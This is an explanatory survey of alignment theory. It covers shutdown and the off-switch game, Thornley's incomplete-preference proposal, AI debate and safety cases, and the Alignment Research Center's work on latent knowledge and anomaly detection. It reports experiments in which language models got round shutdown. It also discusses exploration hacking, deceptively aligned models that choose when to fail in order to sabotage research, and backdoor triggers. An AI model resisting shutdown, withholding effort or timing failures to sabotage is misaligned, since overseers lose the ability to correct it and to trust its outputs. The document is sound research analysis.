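As a solution to the shutdown problem, the game leaves out the hard part. It is more useful as an analysis, because it shows that the difficulty lies in the robot's prior and its model of the human. Because the game's assumptions were explicit, Carey could show that one wrong sign breaks the result. Later papers state these assumptions as conditions. *The Veto Variable* (2026), for example, limits the result to agents with well-founded uncertainty and a correct model of people, and notes that other sources of information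 can undermine it.

### Thornley's incomplete preferences

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), the philosopher Elliott Thornley returns to the original problem, in which the agent's goals may be wrong. He starts from two theorems, one from the 2015 paper and one of his own. Under seemingly innocent conditions, an agent will usually have a preference about when it is shut down. If it is exactly indifferent between a short life and a long one, any small improvement to the long life will make it prefer the long life, and it may then resist shutdown.

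Both theorems assume that the agent's preferences are *complete*, which means that if it has no preference between two options, a slight improvement to one will make it prefer that one. Thornley proposes dropping this assumption. People's preferences are often incomplete. Someone might choose at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and still do so when chocolate chips are added to the mint, even though she always prefers mint with chips to plain mint.

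Thornley wants to train agents to have preferences only between lives of the same length, a condition he calls POST. He proves that if such an agent also meets some other conditions, it maximises expected utility while ignoring how likely each length is.

Suppose an agent that leaves its off switch alone earns 1 in a short life and 3 in a long one. Blocking the switch takes effort that reduces each payoff by 1, to 0 or 2, but raises the chance of a long life from 10 to 90 percent. An ordinary agent blocks the switch because doing so raises its average payoff from 1.2 to 1.8. Thornley's agent compares short lives with short lives and long lives with long ones. Leaving the switch alone is better in both comparisons, so it does that, even if its goal is to make paperclips.

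The argument depends on resistance making it harder for the agent to achieve its goals. If blocking the switch gave the agent a small benefit at every length, it would block the switch, as in Carey's case of the useful detour. Thornley expects resistance to take time and energy that the agent could use to pursue its goals, which is plausible in most cases but not guaranteed.

The essay *What’s Hard About The Shutdown Problem* agrees that the desired behaviour requires incomplete preferences, but argues that such preferences tend to become complete. Suppose people would press the button on half of all days. An agent could cause presses on days when its work is going badly, and prevent an equal number on days when it is going well. The button would be pressed just as often, but people would no longer control when. Thornley replied in the comments that this process can create preferences where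 the agent had none, but can't reverse those it already has, and the agent already prefers not to give anything up to resist.

Thornley's proposal has also led to experiments. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) tests a training method that reduces an agent's reward for repeatedly choosing lives of the same length. In four language models, the share of answers in which the model accepted a loss to influence the time of shutdown was 5 to 20 percentage points lower than after conventional training. The models had not practised on such choices, so this is early evidence that the training generalises, but it did not eliminate the behaviour.

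In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), David Thorstad objects that the agents trained by Cullen and colleagues collect fewer coins than they could. In one of the small grid games, an agent can press a button to make the game longer and collect more coins, but the trained agent presses it only about half the time. If the longer game offered 100 coins and the shorter one 1, the agent would average about 50. It would still get the top score for usefulness, because Cullen and colleagues score an agent against the best it could do in a game of the same length. Thorstad calls the missing coins a "safety tax". Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense.

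Thorstad also doubts that Thornley's theorem shows that shutdown would be difficult in an emergency. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than not, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an AI that preferred to keep running might change its mind when people told it to stop, because the request is evidence of danger. Like the off-switch game, this argument assumes that the machine cares what people want. Thorstad replies that an AI could fall well short of full alignment and still care enough not to cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning.

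The experiments he reviews partly support both sides. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got round the shutdown 88 to 95 percent of the time. Telling them to allow it reduced the rate to 2 percent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. In a follow-up on three models, researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the resistance by explaining exactly how to comply. Much of the resistance may therefore have been confusion about which instruction took priority, though it isn't very reassuring if an off switch works only with the right wording.

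### Applying the checks to both proposals

The off-switch game does badly on the first check. It doesn't include a model that earns high ratings through flattery, because the human in the game knows what the action is worth. It also doesn't include a model that waits for one decisive chance. Thornley's framework covers a model with the wrong goal, but only if training has instilled POST. A deceptively aligned model could choose trajectory lengths at random during training and stop doing so later. Thornley argues that a condition this simple should be easier to instil than full alignment, perhaps before a model starts working against its trainers.

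Unsafe systems can satisfy both formal statements. Carey's faulty robot is uncertain, treats the human's orders as evidence, and maximises what it believes to be her utility. An agent that satisfies POST could do enormous damage in pursuit of paperclips before anyone switched it off. Thornley accepts this and offers POST only as a third line of defence, in case developers fail both to align an AI fully and to make it reliably averse to resisting shutdown.

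The off-switch game offers a good way to remove the added assumption about human error, since 9 − 11p shows exactly how the value of waiting falls as errors become more likely. It offers no similar way to handle errors in the robot's model, where a single wrong sign can completely remove the robot's incentive to defer. The equivalent weak point in Thornley's proposal is its assumption that resisting shutdown brings the agent a net loss. His agent leaves the switch alone however small that loss is, but the guarantee fails as soon as resistance benefits the agent.

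## Debate: turning oversight into a problem in complexity theory

The off-switch game assumes that the human knows what the robot's action is worth. Leike thinks the hard part of alignment is that people often won't know this, because capable AI systems will do work that people can't evaluate. Researchers call methods for judging such work *scalable oversight*. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a method in which two AI systems argue about a question in front of a human judge, and training rewards the winner.

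Debate is a good test of the strategy because researchers proved theorems about it, found what the theorems left out, and then tried to build a complete argument for an AI's safety on the repaired versions. Such an argument has to combine several partial guarantees, each of which must establish what the next one assumes.

### How one disputed step settles an argument

Suppose someone asks where to go on holiday. One debater, Alice, says Alaska, and the other, Bob, says Bali. Alice replies that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited one takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to think of passports, because each debater has a reason to bring up whatever the other left out. Debate depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, and Irving and colleagues treat that as an empirical question for each kind of task.

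They supported the idea with an analogy from complexity theory, in which a polynomial-time program replaces the human judge. If the program only checks a single proposed answer, it can handle the problems in NP. If Alice proposes an answer and Bob may object once, it can handle somewhat harder problems, and each further exchange adds more. When the number of exchanges can grow with the length of the question, the judge can decide every problem in PSPACE if both debaters play optimally. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, however long the calculation takes. PSPACE includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns.

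Suppose, for example, that Alice says there are 12 prime numbers up to 32, when there are 11. The rules make her split the count, and she says there are 6 up to 16 and 6 from 17 to 32. Bob knows the second half contains only 5, so he disputes it. Alice splits that half into 3 up to 24 and 3 from 25 to 32, and Bob disputes the second figure. After three more splits, Alice has to claim that 27 is prime. Until then the judge has only checked that her figures add up, and now the judge can refute her by dividing 27 by 3. The 32 numbers took five splits, and 2³⁰⁰ numbers would take 300.

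The judge can also decide after reading very little. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) analyses a version in which Alice writes down the result of every step of a calculation, and Bob either accepts them all or names one he says is wrong. The judge reads the number of that step, Alice's result for it, and the two earlier results it depends on. For a calculation with s simple steps, this is at most log₂ s + 3 bits, or about 33 bits for a billion steps.

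A second debater helps when a calculation depends on human judgement. Complexity theorists proved in the early 1990s that a single untrusted prover can convince a polynomial-time checker of the answer to any PSPACE problem, but their proof turns the calculation into algebra, which requires an exact description of every step. Nobody has such a description of human judgement, so researchers can only treat it as a black box that they consult for verdicts. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that the single-prover theorem is false for calculations that consult a black box. Debate still works for these calculations because one debater can narrow the dispute to a single consultation, which the judge can put to a person.

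### The obfuscated arguments problem

Bob wins the prime-counting game because he always knows which half of the count is wrong. To know that for 2³⁰⁰ numbers, he would have to count the primes himself, which is far beyond any computer. The 2018 theorem allows him to do this because it gives both debaters unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues described their complexity results only as analogies, and researchers soon worried that the best play might be too hard for real debaters.

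*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) showed how serious this was through experiments in which people debated physics problems before human judges. Dishonest debaters first won with ordinary tricks, such as making an ambiguous statement and deciding later what it had meant. The researchers changed the rules to stop them. Their remedy for ambiguous statements, *cross-examination*, was to save a copy of the debater at the moment of the statement and let the opponent question the copy, which doesn't know how the debate has gone since.

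They found no remedy for one strategy, in which a dishonest debater makes a long argument that contains a fatal error, without knowing where the error is. The honest debater can see that the conclusion is wrong but can't find the error either.

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is known not to be prime but that nobody has factored. The dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. The honest debater can run a quick test showing that the number isn't prime, so one of the two claims must be false. But he can't say which without making progress on factoring the number, and whichever claim he challenges, the dishonest debater can split it in the same way.

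Barnes and Christiano didn't think this example would fool a judge, who could learn that factoring is much harder than testing for primes. The physics arguments were harder to dismiss, because honest ones were also long and depended on every step. In one honest argument, the debaters had written out about 30 claims before expanding half of it, and the judge often had to be at least 99 percent sure of a claim for the honest side to win. Whether the argument is honest or dishonest, the judge sees a complicated argument, one debater who says it is probably sound, and another who says it probably contains an error. If a thousand-step argument has one error, a judge who checks one step at random has a one in a thousand chance of finding it.

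Barnes and Christiano concluded that when debaters have limited computing power, the judge can trust essentially only conclusions the debaters could verify with that power, a much smaller class than PSPACE. Long experience can justify an expert's confidence in a claim even when the expert can't write out an argument that a layperson could check step by step. The theorem's assumption that debaters have unlimited computing power removed this difficulty, which is close to what Leike considers the hard part.

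### Two repairs

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras's *doubly-efficient debate* drops the assumption that the honest debater has unlimited computing power. Suppose a model drafts a long legal contract that a person could in principle verify by checking every passage. The honest debater then needs only slightly more computation than that full check, even against a dishonest debater with unlimited computing power. The judge consults a person a fixed number of times, however long the contract is. The result also holds when human judgements are partly random.

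This protocol avoids obfuscation because the debater has to write out the whole argument in a form that people could check. The opponent can then go through it and predict a person's verdict on every step. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an argument in this form may be far too long for an AI to produce, even when the AI's own reasoning is short.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) returns to a protocol that explores only a small part of the argument, but changes Bob's job. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether his estimate is too high or too low. She splits that subclaim the same way, and the process repeats until a person judges the last one. Alice gains in proportion to Bob's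 error if she named the right direction and loses if she named the wrong one. In the middle rounds, where nobody knows the truth, the protocol compares Bob's estimate for a claim with the probability implied by his estimates for its subclaims.

Suppose Alice says a large number is prime, and both debaters know it isn't. She divides the search for its smallest factor into ten ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. Bob doesn't know which claim is false, so he says that exactly one is false and gives each a 90 percent chance of being true. If Alice says one of these estimates is too low and the truth is then revealed, she gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 the other time, for an average of zero. She could gain on average only if she knew where the factor was. Bob therefore no longer has to find the flaw, as long as his probabilities reflect the uncertainty that the evidence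 warrants.

The theorem has two halves. Let d be the number of levels of splitting. If Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and her argument is *stable*, she can earn at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, whatever Bob does. And for any strategy of Alice's there is a Bob who keeps her average earnings to at most

P[Alice's answer is right] / ρ^(d+1) + η,

where a smaller η requires more computation from Bob. Alice therefore does best by giving right answers.

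The number ρ measures stability. If each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion must be wrong with probability at most ρε. For example, suppose nine studies all find that a drug works, and the conclusion is whatever most studies find. At least five would have to be wrong to change it, so ρ is 9/5, or 1.8. A mathematical proof with nine essential steps fails if any one of them does, so its ρ is 9. With five levels of splitting, an honest Alice is guaranteed a reward of about 1/34 for arguments like the drug studies, but only about 1/530,000 for arguments like the proof, which would be hardly detectable in training.

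The safety half of the theorem doesn't require stability. If Alice has only an unstable argument for a true claim, the protocol rejects it, which makes debate less useful but not misleading. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean and use debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

Bob's computation is a more serious limitation. The bound on it includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each split. For nine subclaims, this factor is about 134 million. The bound also grows as 1/η², and η has to be smaller than Alice's reward for the theorem to guarantee anything. Bob's work therefore grows roughly as ρ^(2d), while checking the entire argument takes about q^d steps. On this bound, debate saves computation in deep arguments only if ρ is less than √q. The nine studies meet this condition, since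 ρ is 1.8 and √q is 3, but the nine-step proof doesn't.

The theorem also shows only that a suitable Bob exists, not that ordinary training would find him. The proof constructs him by repeatedly correcting his estimates against the true answers, which would take exponential time to compute.

An earlier version of the main theorem was wrong because it defined stability using each subclaim's probability given the others, when it should have used each subclaim's overall probability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, complexity theorists at Berkeley and the University of Texas, found the mistake, fixed it and became coauthors. This is good evidence that stating problems precisely helps, because people who hadn't devised the protocol could discover that its proof failed.

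The repair, prover–estimator debate, dropped counterarguments and cross-examination, so a dishonest prover may again be able to give a word one meaning in one subclaim and another elsewhere. Nobody has yet combined the two protections in one protocol.

### A safety case with four claims

In safety-critical industries, developers write a *safety case*, an argument from evidence that their system is safe enough for its intended use. In its 2025 research agenda, UK AISI's alignment team proposed sketching these arguments for AI systems that don't exist yet. The team would identify the gaps in each sketch, restate them as well-defined problems in fields such as complexity theory, and fund specialists who had never worked on alignment to solve them. It argued that most of these specialists wouldn't need to understand the full safety case, and that the existing problems alone could occupy ten times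 as many theorists as were then working on alignment.

The first detailed example is *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), which describes a hypothetical, slightly superhuman AI that does research inside an AI company. The AI works in an offline datacentre for perhaps twelve hours, sends out something like a research paper, and is then reset. The company uses debates to assess the AI's actions and paper, and keeps retraining it on the results. The sketch assumes a low-stakes setting.

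The argument requires four claims. Each is partly mathematical:

| Claim | What a proof could establish | What needs other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training has taught the debaters to play about as well as possible | Debaters with realistic computing power could play this well | Training found such debaters, and neither is holding back |
| Debaters who play this well make mistakes in at most a small fraction of cases | A short debate gives about the same result as examining every possible argument | Examining every argument would lead to the truth, and the human judges have no serious systematic bias |
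| The error rate stays below ε during use | Retraining corrects errors fast enough, given assumptions about learning | The company has set up the retraining properly, and nobody disables it |
| An error rate of ε can't lead to an unacceptable outcome | How many bad actions are likely in one run | How many bad actions a disaster would take |

The second claim is the most mathematical, and prover–estimator debate is meant to prove it. But the theorem requires a lot from the rest of the argument. Suppose the company wants right answers more than 95 percent of the time, from arguments like the nine studies with five levels of splitting. Training must then bring each debater within about 0.0003 of the best payoff it could get. All but about 3 questions in 10,000 must also have stable arguments, and the same proportion must have arguments that Alice can answer in full. The first claim in the table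 would have to establish that training can be this precise, and Buhl and colleagues have only weak evidence that it can. Cryptographers can use universal composability to show when secure parts remain secure together. Here people have to check each guarantee against the next one's assumptions by hand.

Experiments don't yet fill the gap. Debate has helped judges when the debaters knew something that the judges didn't. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024), for instance, used questions about short stories that the judge couldn't read. According to Buhl and colleagues, as of May 2025 these gains had not carried over to debates where the judge had the same information, and most experiments had used simple debates with little splitting into subclaims. Those experiments therefore hardly tested the part of the method that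 the theorems are about. Buhl and colleagues say that current techniques are not enough to turn their sketch into a strong safety argument.

Some safety engineers might object to the whole approach. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases for justifying a finished system, whereas established industries use safety cases throughout a system's life to reduce hazards. The debate sketch partly avoids this criticism because it is meant to guide research long before anyone builds the system. But it starts from a favoured technique and considers the hazards only at the end. It names false research, malicious code and escape from the datacentre as the three ways the AI could cause harm, but works through only the first.

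### What the game leaves out

A success rate of 1 − ε is a much weaker guarantee if the agent can choose when to fail. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions in a run and ε is 0.1 percent, so it makes about ten mistakes. Suppose too that sabotaging a research project takes bad actions at five particular moments. If mistakes are random and independent, the chance of a mistake at all five moments is 0.001⁵, or one in 10¹⁵. But an agent that can choose its mistakes will make them at exactly those moments, failing on only 0.05 percent of its actions, half the permitted rate. Learning theory usually provides guarantees about averages like this one, and UK AISI acknowledges that the worst case for safety is a model that controls when it fails.

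Buhl and colleagues accept this and assume that every remaining error is as harmful as it could be. Their argument then works only if sabotage takes more bad actions than the agent can fit into one run, so they reset the datacentre after each run. They note this might not be enough, since copies of one model might make matching choices without communicating. For high-stakes settings, they hope to debate proposed actions before the agent carries them out, but say this would only partly solve the problem.

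The first claim could fail because of *exploration hacking*, in which a model deliberately avoids trying certain behaviors during training. Training can reinforce only what a model tries, so a debater can keep people from learning a winning counterargument by never using it. The theorem describes debaters who have found their best strategies, so it doesn't apply to models that avoid using them. A deceptively aligned model would have a reason to withhold arguments this way.

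Buhl and colleagues suggest testing whether Bob held back by training him further while Alice stays fixed. If Alice's reward hardly falls, that is some evidence that she wasn't exploiting him. They prefer this to looking for deception directly, because whether a model is passing up reward is a more precise question than whether it is scheming. This seems to be progress in stating the problem, but they don't know how to answer the question reliably and call this a major gap.

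Human error threatens the second claim. The theorems take a person's verdict on the final subclaim as the truth. Random mistakes matter little, because they average out over many debates, but debaters can exploit systematic ones. If judges always overrate claims that come with a graph, debaters will learn to steer every dispute towards a graph. The same problem arises when a training score rewards flattery, but here it occurs at the last step of the debate.

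UK AISI wants protocols that stop the prover from asking people questions they are likely to get wrong, even when nobody knows in advance which questions those are. A reader of the agenda doubted that anyone could formalise this requirement before applying it, because every error is systematic in a detailed enough model of people. The objection is fair, but a protocol might need only a limit on how often people are wrong, without having to explain their errors.

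### Giving the gaps to outside specialists

The Alignment Project pays for this outside work. It launched in 2025 as a £15 million fund, according to the UK government's *The Alignment Project*. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* quoted Geoffrey Irving, who co-invented debate and was AISI's chief scientist at the time, as saying that progress on alignment was "not happening fast enough". By February 2026 the total was £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The first grants went to projects in eight countries. The Alignment Project also lists Anthropic, Microsoft and the Canadian and Australian governments' AI safety institutes among its backers. Its advisers include Shafi Goldwasser, who helped define semantic security for encryption.

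The Alignment Project's *Computational Complexity Theory* says that every existing debate protocol is insufficient in some way, and restates the gaps as ten problems about improving the protocols. A specialist could start on some of these now, such as removing one of the factors from the bound on Bob's computation, or proving that nobody can construct Bob in polynomial time. Another is whether the original definition of stability was right, and the error in the theorem has since shown that it wasn't. Others still contain most of the original difficulty. For example, "Find a protocol that prevents exploration hacking and prove it correct" becomes a problem in complexity theory only after someone has defined what a model is doing when it holds back.

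*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026), one of the fund's results, objects that debate needs two equally able models, one of which is truthful. It shows that a single untrusted model is enough if the task is *robust*, meaning that its result stays the same when a small fraction ε of the human judgements it uses are wrong.

In the simplest protocol, the model carries out the whole task, predicts every human judgement it needs, and sends a short cryptographic fingerprint that prevents it from changing those predictions later. It then proves that the predictions lead to its stated result. The checker picks 2/ε of the predictions at random and has people check them. If more than a fraction ε of all the predictions are wrong, the chance of missing every wrong one is at most (1 − ε)^(2/ε), which is less than 14 percent, and repeating the procedure makes that chance as small as needed.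 If no more than a fraction ε are wrong, the result is still correct. With ε at 1 percent, each round takes 200 human judgements, whether the whole task involves ten thousand or ten million.

This doesn't contradict the failure of single-prover proofs for black boxes, because robustness excludes the tasks that cause that failure. In those tasks, one wrong judgement among millions can change the result, and random checks will almost certainly miss it. Chen and colleagues argue that robustness is natural where people are involved, since a conclusion that one mistaken person could overturn isn't worth much. But their own introductory example, a legal contract in which every passage must be correct, isn't robust. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras used the same example because a single misplaced comma has cost companies millions. Asking several people about each passage would protect against careless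 judges, but random checks could still miss one bad clause that a model put in a long contract.

Their protocol also requires the checker to have a description of the task detailed enough that the checker could carry it out given more time. Chen and colleagues leave open whether anything similar is possible for tasks that people don't know how to do.

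## The Alignment Research Center: from reading a model's knowledge to analysing random networks

Debate relies on AI systems to give people the information they need. Paul Christiano, one of its inventors, also wanted a way to find a model's knowledge without trusting its answers. In 2021 he founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that has worked on this ever since. Its researchers have replaced the problem with a simpler one several times, and by 2026 they were calculating the average outputs of networks that have random weights and so contain no knowledge.

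### Eliciting latent knowledge

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) returned to Christiano's example of an AI model that picks plans by predicting what cameras will show. Suppose the cameras watch a diamond in a vault. A plan that keeps thieves out and a plan that puts a photograph of the diamond in front of each camera lead to equally good videos. But to predict the second video, the model has to represent the photograph somewhere in its internal state. The problem is to train another network, the *reporter*, to read that state and truthfully answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?"

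Developers can train the reporter on cases where people know the answer, but two very different reporters would do equally well on them. The *direct translator* puts what the model has worked out about the diamond into human terms. The *human simulator* works out what a person watching the video would believe and reports that. Their answers differ only when the person would be wrong, and people can't correctly label those cases.

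Christiano and colleagues used the method he had described earlier that year. They proposed ways of training the reporter, then looked for any plausible case in which the training would produce the human simulator instead. One proposal gives the people who label the data more time and AI assistants. But the reporter could simulate these better-informed people, and a powerful enough model would still know things they had missed. Another proposal favours simpler reporters. But if the model's concepts are very unlike people's, translating them could take a more complicated network than imitating a person.

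ARC then offered prizes for new ideas. Its *ELK prize results* ("ELK" stands for eliciting latent knowledge) describes a proposal that uses pairs of worlds with identical videos, where the diamond is safe in one and stolen in the other. A human simulator has to give the same answers in both, so developers could reward reporters whose answers differ. But a reporter could earn this reward by changing an unimportant detail in its answers and still calling the diamond safe both times.

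The problem was already a special case. In a talk also called *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano argued that a solution would go much of the way towards safety even if it worked only for straightforward knowledge, which the model clearly has and people could easily put into words. Such a solution would cover whether a diamond is in a vault but not whether a plan would leave people better off, so someone would still have to decide what to ask the reporter.

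### Looking for the normal reason

By the end of 2022, ARC had moved to a question that needs no translation. In *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, Christiano proposed collecting examples in which the diamond appears on camera because it is really there, then explaining, in terms of the network's weights, why the model predicts this. For each new plan, developers would check whether the same explanation still accounts for the prediction.

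For example, the explanation might be that the cameras receive light from an arrangement of atoms that stays the same from one frame to the next. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the video looks the same but the explanation no longer applies. In principle, an algorithm could detect this even if nobody knew how the model represents diamonds.

This might also catch deceptive alignment. Christiano imagined a predictor with a hidden goal of making paperclips, which answers honestly during training to survive. Its answers during training depend on its beliefs about the world. If it later starts lying to help a robot rebellion, its answers vary for a different reason, which a detector could flag. He suggested *backdoors* as a cleaner test case, in which an attacker trains a network to misbehave on a secret trigger and the defender has to recognise the trigger when it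 appears.

The plan needed a definition of "explanation" weaker than proof, because nobody expects to prove much about a large network. ARC's candidate is the *heuristic argument*, which presumes that quantities are independent until someone points out a connection. Mathematicians reason this way about twin primes, pairs such as 11 and 13. Near a million, about one number in 14 is prime, so if n and n + 2 were independent, both would be prime about one time in 190. Adding up these chances for every n predicts about 6,250 pairs below a million, but there are 8,169. The prediction is off because n and n + 2 are not independent. If n is odd, then n + 2 is odd too, and there are similar connections for divisibility by 3, 5 and so on. Allowing for these raises the prediction to about 8,250.

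ARC conjectures that whenever a computation's result is far from what a heuristic argument predicts, there is a reason that can in principle be stated fairly briefly. ARC calls this the *no-coincidence principle*. Christiano thought that finding such explanations for a large model would be quite difficult and might well be impossible.

### Estimating rare catastrophes

Explanations could also help developers estimate the chance of an event that is too rare to see in tests. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) supposes that developers have a detector for catastrophic outputs and want to train a model until it almost never sets the detector off. If a catastrophe happens once in 10¹⁸ inputs, they would have to run about 10¹⁸ inputs to see one. But they might look inside the networks and find that the detector goes off only when three independent conditions hold together. If each condition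 holds one time in a million, they can estimate each probability from about a million inputs and multiply the results, using about three million runs instead of 10¹⁸.

As with safety tests that share a blind spot, the estimate would be far too low if the conditions tended to occur together.

Assuming a reliable detector also removes ARC's original difficulty, which was that people couldn't tell whether the diamond was still there. ARC acknowledges that a model smarter than the detector could fool it, but treats this as a separate problem and expects its methods to help there too.

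*A bird's eye view of ARC's research* reports that, in early experiments, a method inspired by heuristic arguments estimated the chance of rare outputs from small language models better than random sampling did. It did not beat methods that search for inputs likely to cause the rare output.

### The matching sampling principle

Until 2025, ARC had no standard for when an estimate was good enough. It then settled on doing at least as well as random sampling. Let M be a network with parameters θ that takes a context c and a random input x. The task is to estimate its average output over x. According to the *matching sampling principle*, every type of network has an estimator G, and every θ has an explanation π not much longer than θ itself, such that for any ε above zero

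average over c of [G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x M(c, x)]² ≤ ε² · average over c of Var_x M(c, x).

G may take about as long as 1/ε² runs of the network, and the right-hand side is the squared error that 1/ε² random samples would give. If ε is 0.01, G is compared with 10,000 samples. The contexts prevent π from simply containing the answer, because it has no room to list a separate average for every context.

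G must also be *mechanistic*, a word that ARC has not formally defined. Roughly, the estimator may not assume that inputs it hasn't checked behave like those it has. Suppose a heuristic argument puts the average output at 0, and the estimator tries 100 of the 2ⁿ possible inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would put the average at about 1. A mechanistic estimator returns 100/2ⁿ, because it has been given nothing that connects those 100 inputs to the others. If the network does always output 1, π has to include the reason. This restriction makes sense for a model that may be behaving well only because someone is testing it, though it seems perverse for an ordinary program.

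ARC thinks such an estimator can compete because it can use a circuit's structure to save work. Suppose a circuit reads 100 bits and outputs 1 on 49 percent of inputs, while a simple heuristic argument gives an estimate of 50 percent. Detecting the difference by sampling takes about 10,000 runs. If π includes the fact that only the first 10 bits matter, the estimator can run all 1,024 combinations of them and get the exact answer.

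The principle guarantees only that an explanation exists. ARC therefore has a second version, in which another algorithm tracks the network's training and builds the explanation along the way. This takes about as long as the training, so each model would cost developers roughly twice as much. The explanation could be as hard for people to read as the network, because only the estimator has to use it.

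### Networks with random weights

ARC next simplified the problem by setting training aside. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, studied networks with random weights, which need no explanation because any structure they have arises by chance. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a plain network whose layers each feed into the next. Each neuron multiplies the previous layer's outputs by its weights, adds up the results and, in most of the experiments, replaces a negative total with zero. The inputs are random numbers drawn from a bell curve. The researchers estimated the networks' average outputs without running them on any inputs.

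For one neuron, this is a standard calculation. Suppose the neuron receives two independent inputs, each following a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and computes z = 3x₁ + 4x₂. Then z also follows a bell curve, with mean 0 and variance 9 + 16 = 25, so its standard deviation is 5. The neuron then replaces negative values with zero, so its average output is 5/√(2π), or about 1.995. An estimate of this average from 10,000 random inputs would have a standard error of about 0.03.

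The next layer is harder because its inputs are correlated and no longer follow a bell curve. Wu and colleagues describe the distribution of these inputs by its *cumulants*. The first-order cumulants are the averages, the second-order are the variances and covariances, and the higher orders measure how the distribution departs from a bell curve. Exact rules give the cumulants of a weighted sum. For the step that removes negative values, the algorithm uses an approximation that omits terms that are small when layers are wide. If it tracks cumulants up to order K in layers of n neurons, its squared error is proportional to 1/nᴷ.

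For a fixed number of layers, they proved that their best algorithm reaches a squared error of ε² in time proportional to n/ε², compared with n²/ε² for sampling. The proof requires ε² to be at most about 1/n² and covers networks that apply a polynomial to each sum instead of setting negative sums to zero. In experiments with 256 neurons per layer, the best versions of the algorithm beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, the algorithm began to lose to sampling once it tracked fourth-order cumulants.

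The results on rare events are closer to ARC's purpose. The researchers estimated how often an output would cross a high threshold, using about as much computation as drawing 5,695 samples. Sampling with that much computation is worse than guessing zero for events rarer than one in 5,695. The cumulant method's error was under 30 percent for events a hundred times rarer, about one in 570,000.

To return to trained networks, they propose treating the weights as a structured part, which training has selected, plus a random part, but they haven't worked this out. In a first attempt, they trained a small network to imitate a random one by minimising a calculated error instead of a sampled one. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because half-trained weights are no longer random. In *AlgZoo*, Hilton (2026) reports that the largest trained model ARC more or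 less fully understands has 32 parameters, and that substantial effort on one with 432 had failed. By comparison, the random networks with four hidden layers have more than 300,000 parameters.

### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In 2026, ARC and the contest platform AIcrowd invited the public to improve on ARC's methods. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, ARC acknowledged that these methods break down as networks get deeper. Entrants received the weights of random networks and a fixed computing budget, and could use any method, including sampling. ARC strongly expected the best methods to avoid sampling entirely.

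In Phase 1, the networks had 32 layers of 256 neurons. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reported that the best methods were mostly variations of sampling. A participant's survey, *A technique census of Phase 1*, reported that the measured gain from ARC's third-order method fell from a factor of 46 at depth 4 to 1.3 at depth 32, and that the fourth-order method ran out of memory. A simpler method that tracks only the first two orders had about 40 times the squared error of plain sampling. Each layer adds a small error to the estimated averages, and later layers do not reduce it. The survey covers only published methods, so it leaves out the leading entrants, who published nothing.

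For Phase 2 the organisers made the networks four times wider and half as deep to make cumulant methods more competitive. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error depends on the ratio of depth to width, which this change reduced from 1/8 to 1/64. The change could look like altering the problem to suit the solution, but large language models also have low ratios. GPT-3, for example, had 96 layers of width 12,288, a ratio of 1/128. At least one Phase 2 entrant built on ARC's third-order method. Entries closed on 17 October, with winners due on 15 November, but the clearest published evidence still comes from Phase 1, and it went against ARC's prediction.

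### A formal substitute for "mechanistic"

ARC also tried to replace "mechanistic", the one informal word in its principle, with an exact condition. With m samples, the squared error of sampling is proportional to 1/m. The sum of these errors over every m is proportional to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit. An estimator whose error shrinks only slightly faster, for example in proportion to 1/(m(log m)²), has a finite total. ARC conjectured that a mechanistic estimator with a finite total always exists. Researchers could then have asked AI systems to search for any estimator with a finite total, an exact target, and hoped that the result would be mechanistic.

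In *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) report finding such estimators for several problems, including the fraction of assignments that satisfy a random list of conditions. After about six months, just as they were about to publish, an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to a closely related conjecture, which makes the main conjecture very likely false. The team verified the counterexample in Lean.

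Another flaw in the substitute was that *quasi-Monte Carlo* methods, which spread their samples evenly instead of choosing them at random, often achieve a finite total even though they are not mechanistic. An AI told to search for finite totals might therefore have returned the kind of method that ARC wanted to exclude.

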